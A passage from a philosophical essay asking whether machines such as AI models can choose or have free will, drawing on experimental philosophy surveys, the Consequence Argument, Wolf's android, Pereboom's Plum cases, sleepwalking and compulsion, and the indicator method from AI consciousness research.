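In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) asked 25 participants whether a self-driving car acted freely when John sat in it without touching the steering wheel, and whether John acted freely when he touched the wheel. They attributed free will more consistently to the human than to the machine. With so few participants, all from a Spanish-speaking population, the study gives very little idea of what people in general think. The car is also a poor test, since someone else decides where it goes.

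Opinions about machine minds can shift quickly. The Sentience Institute surveyed nationally representative samples of US adults in 2021 and 2023, and in 2023 one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. The survey didn't ask about choice, but if people attribute free will to robots more readily when they believe the robots can feel, they may also become more willing to say that machines choose, even if the machines haven't changed. Someone who thinks the ordinary use of "choose" decides the question would then have to accept that the machines had begun to choose.

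It is also hard to know what participants imagine. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) challenge a claim they consider central to the field, that common sense regards free will as compatible with determinism. They argue that people who read about a deterministic world often still assume that decisions in it are not determined. Participants may similarly hold on to their assumptions about robots. Nahmias and colleagues themselves suspect that people still think of robots as fully programmed after reading a few sentences about learning.

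On Deery's view, none of this would matter much, because what people believe about free choice does not determine what it is, just as whales would not be fish even if most people in a survey said they were.

### If the human case is open too

The incompatibilists' best-known argument is the Consequence Argument. In a deterministic world, everything people do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. Nobody can change the past or the laws, so the argument concludes that nobody can change what follows from them, including their own future actions.

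According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, compatibilists have traditionally answered by denying either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and both answers have theoretical drawbacks. The article then criticises newer attempts by List and two other philosophers to show that determinism is no threat.

An incompatibilist cannot yet say whether Maria chose freely, because nobody knows whether her decision was determined. If physicists showed that it was, neither she nor the program would have chosen freely. If it was not, she would still need control over the outcome, since an undetermined decision may be mere luck. If neuroscientists discovered where chance enters human decisions and how people still control them, engineers could ask whether a machine could be built the same way. Connecting the booking program to a quantum random number generator would copy only the element of chance,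 which nobody thinks is enough for free choice.

The four views therefore need different things from the study of people:

| View of "choice" | What we need to know about people | What discovery about people would change the verdict on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural kind | The process, or cluster of capacities, behind the usual cases | That machines share it, or that they lack it |
| Functional | What job choosing does | That the job includes something we had left out |
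| Ordinary use | When speakers call something a choice | None about the brain, unless it changed how people speak |
| Incompatibilist | Whether people's decisions are undetermined but under their control | That they are, and how |

Only the natural-kind and incompatibilist views give a reason to postpone the verdict until brain research is much further along. Even on those views, we may be able to rule some things out sooner, just as assayers could tell gold from fool's gold centuries before anyone knew the structure of a gold atom.

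### The parity argument

Some people use our ignorance about human choice to defend machines. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone says that a machine does not choose because it has a certain feature. Its output might be fixed in advance, for example.
2. She also believes that people choose.
3. If people have this feature when they choose, the feature cannot rule out choice.
4. So she needs good reason to think that people lack it.
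5. She also needs good reason to think that it matters, since machines differ from people in many ways that have nothing to do with choice, such as having no blood.
6. Until she has both, the feature does not justify her in denying that the machine chooses.

The conclusion is about what she may reasonably claim. The machine may still fail to choose, for this reason or another.

The argument has no force against someone who doesn't accept step 2. Such a person might think that AI systems certainly lack free will but be unsure about human beings. She takes free will to be a mind's power to bring about events in a way that neither physical causes nor chance can explain. A model's output, she says, depends only on its input, its internal numbers and any random numbers the software draws, so running it again with all of these unchanged would produce the same output. Anyone who doubts this can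 build a small model and follow every step. She strongly feels that she could have kept her hand down when she raised it a moment ago, but she admits that the feeling may be an illusion.

Her position is consistent and doesn't depend on an account of human choice. She has defined a property precisely enough to see that a computer's operations rule it out. But she can't conclude that people choose and machines only compute, because she has left open whether people have the property.

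She would also find it hard to satisfy step 5. In her thought experiment, every chance event happens again in exactly the same way, so neither a quantum source of random numbers nor chance in the brain would change her verdict. She requires a third factor besides causes and chance. Compatibilists don't think choice needs one, and neither do libertarians who hold that undetermined events in the brain are part of how people decide.

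The philosopher Susan Wolf offers a better candidate for a relevant difference. She imagines an android whose makers have programmed its thoughts. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes her comparison of the makers to an author creating a character, or to a magician who completely controls someone's thoughts and movements. Wolf concludes that the android is not a free and responsible being. We hardly need brain research to satisfy step 4, because we know that parents and teachers do not have such control over anyone. Step 5 is also plausible, since few of us think that a magician's puppet chooses.

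It is less clear that actual AI systems have this feature. Nobody wrote "rabbit" into Claude's poem, for example. Developers shape a model's dispositions through training but often can't predict what it will do or explain why, so they have more influence than parents have but less than the magician. Wolf's comparison fits a scripted machine much better than a language model.

The argument still allows us to deny that some machines choose. A program that looks up its chess moves in a table doesn't compare options. People do seem to compare them, at least some of the time, since Maoz's subjects took longer to choose between evenly matched organisations when real money was at stake. Comparison also seems relevant to choice, because a choice has to depend on how the agent sees its options. So a reaction-time experiment and a definition give us some reason to deny that the program chooses. Not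 everyone will accept the last step, but those who reject it will do so because of what they think choice is, which no brain scan would settle.

Someone who claims that a machine does choose has a similar burden. If she points to a way the machine resembles people, such as the curve that word sampling shares with judgements of brightness, she has to show that the resemblance is relevant to choosing.

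### When people do not choose

People already distinguish choices from other behaviour without a complete theory of choice. In 1987, Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home and killed his mother-in-law. He had no motive, got on well with the family and had a history of disturbed sleep, and sleep specialists testified that he had been sleepwalking. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. People who still doubt the verdict dispute whether he was really asleep. They don't say that the court should have waited for neuroscientists to explain how waking people decide.

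An epileptic seizure may make someone smack his lips or pluck at his clothes while he is barely aware of his surroundings. These movements serve no aim of his, and he doesn't stop if someone gives him a reason to. Compulsion is a harder case. A man who washes his hands for the fortieth time today knows they are clean and may wish he could stop. He would probably leave the sink if the house caught fire, so he still responds to some reasons. But he has lost much or all of his ability to act on his own judgement that washing is pointless.

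Sleepwalking, seizures and compulsion affect different things, but in each the behaviour fails to respond normally to what the person knows or values. We can look for similar failures in a machine. If a fault makes the booking program send the same request four hundred times after the restaurant has confirmed, that is something like a seizure. We can say the program did not choose to do this without settling whether it ever chooses. If a model picks whatever option comes first on the list, its aims have little to do with the result. When Lindsey and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make a line of verse end in "green", the word came from them in roughly the way the bridegroom's love came from the hypnotist.

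We can recognise these failures without knowing when a machine does choose. If a healthy adult is awake, under no pressure and free of compulsions, we assume that she chooses, because we already take people to be beings that can choose. A thermostat is also free of compulsions, but we do not assume that it chooses. Some of the evidence about people is also useless for machines. A sleep specialist can look for brain waves typical of deep sleep, but a computer has nothing comparable.

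### Borrowing a method from consciousness research

Consciousness researchers have a similar problem, because they have to judge machines while their theories of human consciousness still conflict. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues worked out what each of several scientific theories of consciousness would require of a computer system. One theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, so one requirement is a shared store of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents. This gave them fourteen indicator properties, and the more of these a system has, the stronger a candidate for consciousness it is. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one. Butlin, Long and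 colleagues set out the method again in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025).

One of the fourteen indicators already comes close to describing choice. It requires a system to learn from feedback and select outputs to pursue goals, especially where this means responding flexibly to competing goals.

We could draw up a similar list for choice. McCarthy would require that the system represent the results of several actions and compare them. List would add that its goals must make the difference to what it does, and Barandiaran and colleagues that its standards of success must be its own. We could add from the clinical cases that it must respond to relevant reasons and not to the order in which the options appear. Researchers can investigate each of these criteria in a particular machine, and they have begun to do so.

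Butlin and colleagues' method relies on the working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness. A list for choice would need a similar hypothesis, and anyone who thinks that choosing requires living tissue or an undetermined future would reject it from the start.

It would also be harder to add up the results. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the functional view, 30% in the natural-kind view and 20% in incompatibilism, and thinks that the chance that a given agent chooses is 80%, 20% and 5% on these views respectively. She might calculate

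0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.47

and report that the agent probably falls just short. This makes sense if the views are competing theories about one thing, as the theories of consciousness are meant to be. But they may partly be different decisions about how to use the word "choice". In that case 47% is not the probability of anything, any more than one could average the two meanings of "bank". It would be more useful to report which indicators the agent has and let readers apply their own view.

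### If nobody chooses freely

Some philosophers and scientists think that even people lack free will. Derk Pereboom supports this view with a parity argument. He imagines a man called Plum, who murders someone for selfish reasons and meets all the usual compatibilist conditions for moral responsibility. In the first version of the story, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they only programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing has had the same effect. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum does not deserve blame in the first version and that no step from one version to the next makes a relevant difference. If he is right, nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame, and he doubts that adding chance to the world would change that.

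Some compatibilists respond to this argument by saying that Plum is responsible even in the first case, provided he really meets their conditions. Others say that control by another agent differs from ordinary causes, as Wolf's android example also suggests.

The neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Determined* (2023) without such stories. He accepts that people form intentions and act on them, but he traces those intentions back to the state of the brain a second earlier, hormones that morning, and then childhood, genes and culture, none of which the person controlled. His evidence shows how much lies outside a person's control. List denies that choice requires control over all of it, and Sapolsky's evidence cannot settle that philosophical question.

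If these sceptics are right, people lack the freedom in question, and so do machines, at least as long as machines are also products of causes they did not control. We could reach that verdict without examining any machines. But Pereboom and Sapolsky mainly deny the kind of freedom that would make someone deserve blame or praise. Pereboom allows that people deliberate, and that their deliberation affects what they do even if it was determined. So choice may be possible without that kind of freedom, though an incompatibilist will object that the other options were never open.

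The second version of Plum is the closest to a designed machine. Most readers wonder whether he deserves punishment, but few doubt that he decided to kill. If being programmed at the start does not stop Plum from deciding, it can't be what stops the booking program from deciding. A sceptic still has to distinguish Maria's booking from Kenneth Parks's drive, and then ask which of the two the program's booking resembles more.
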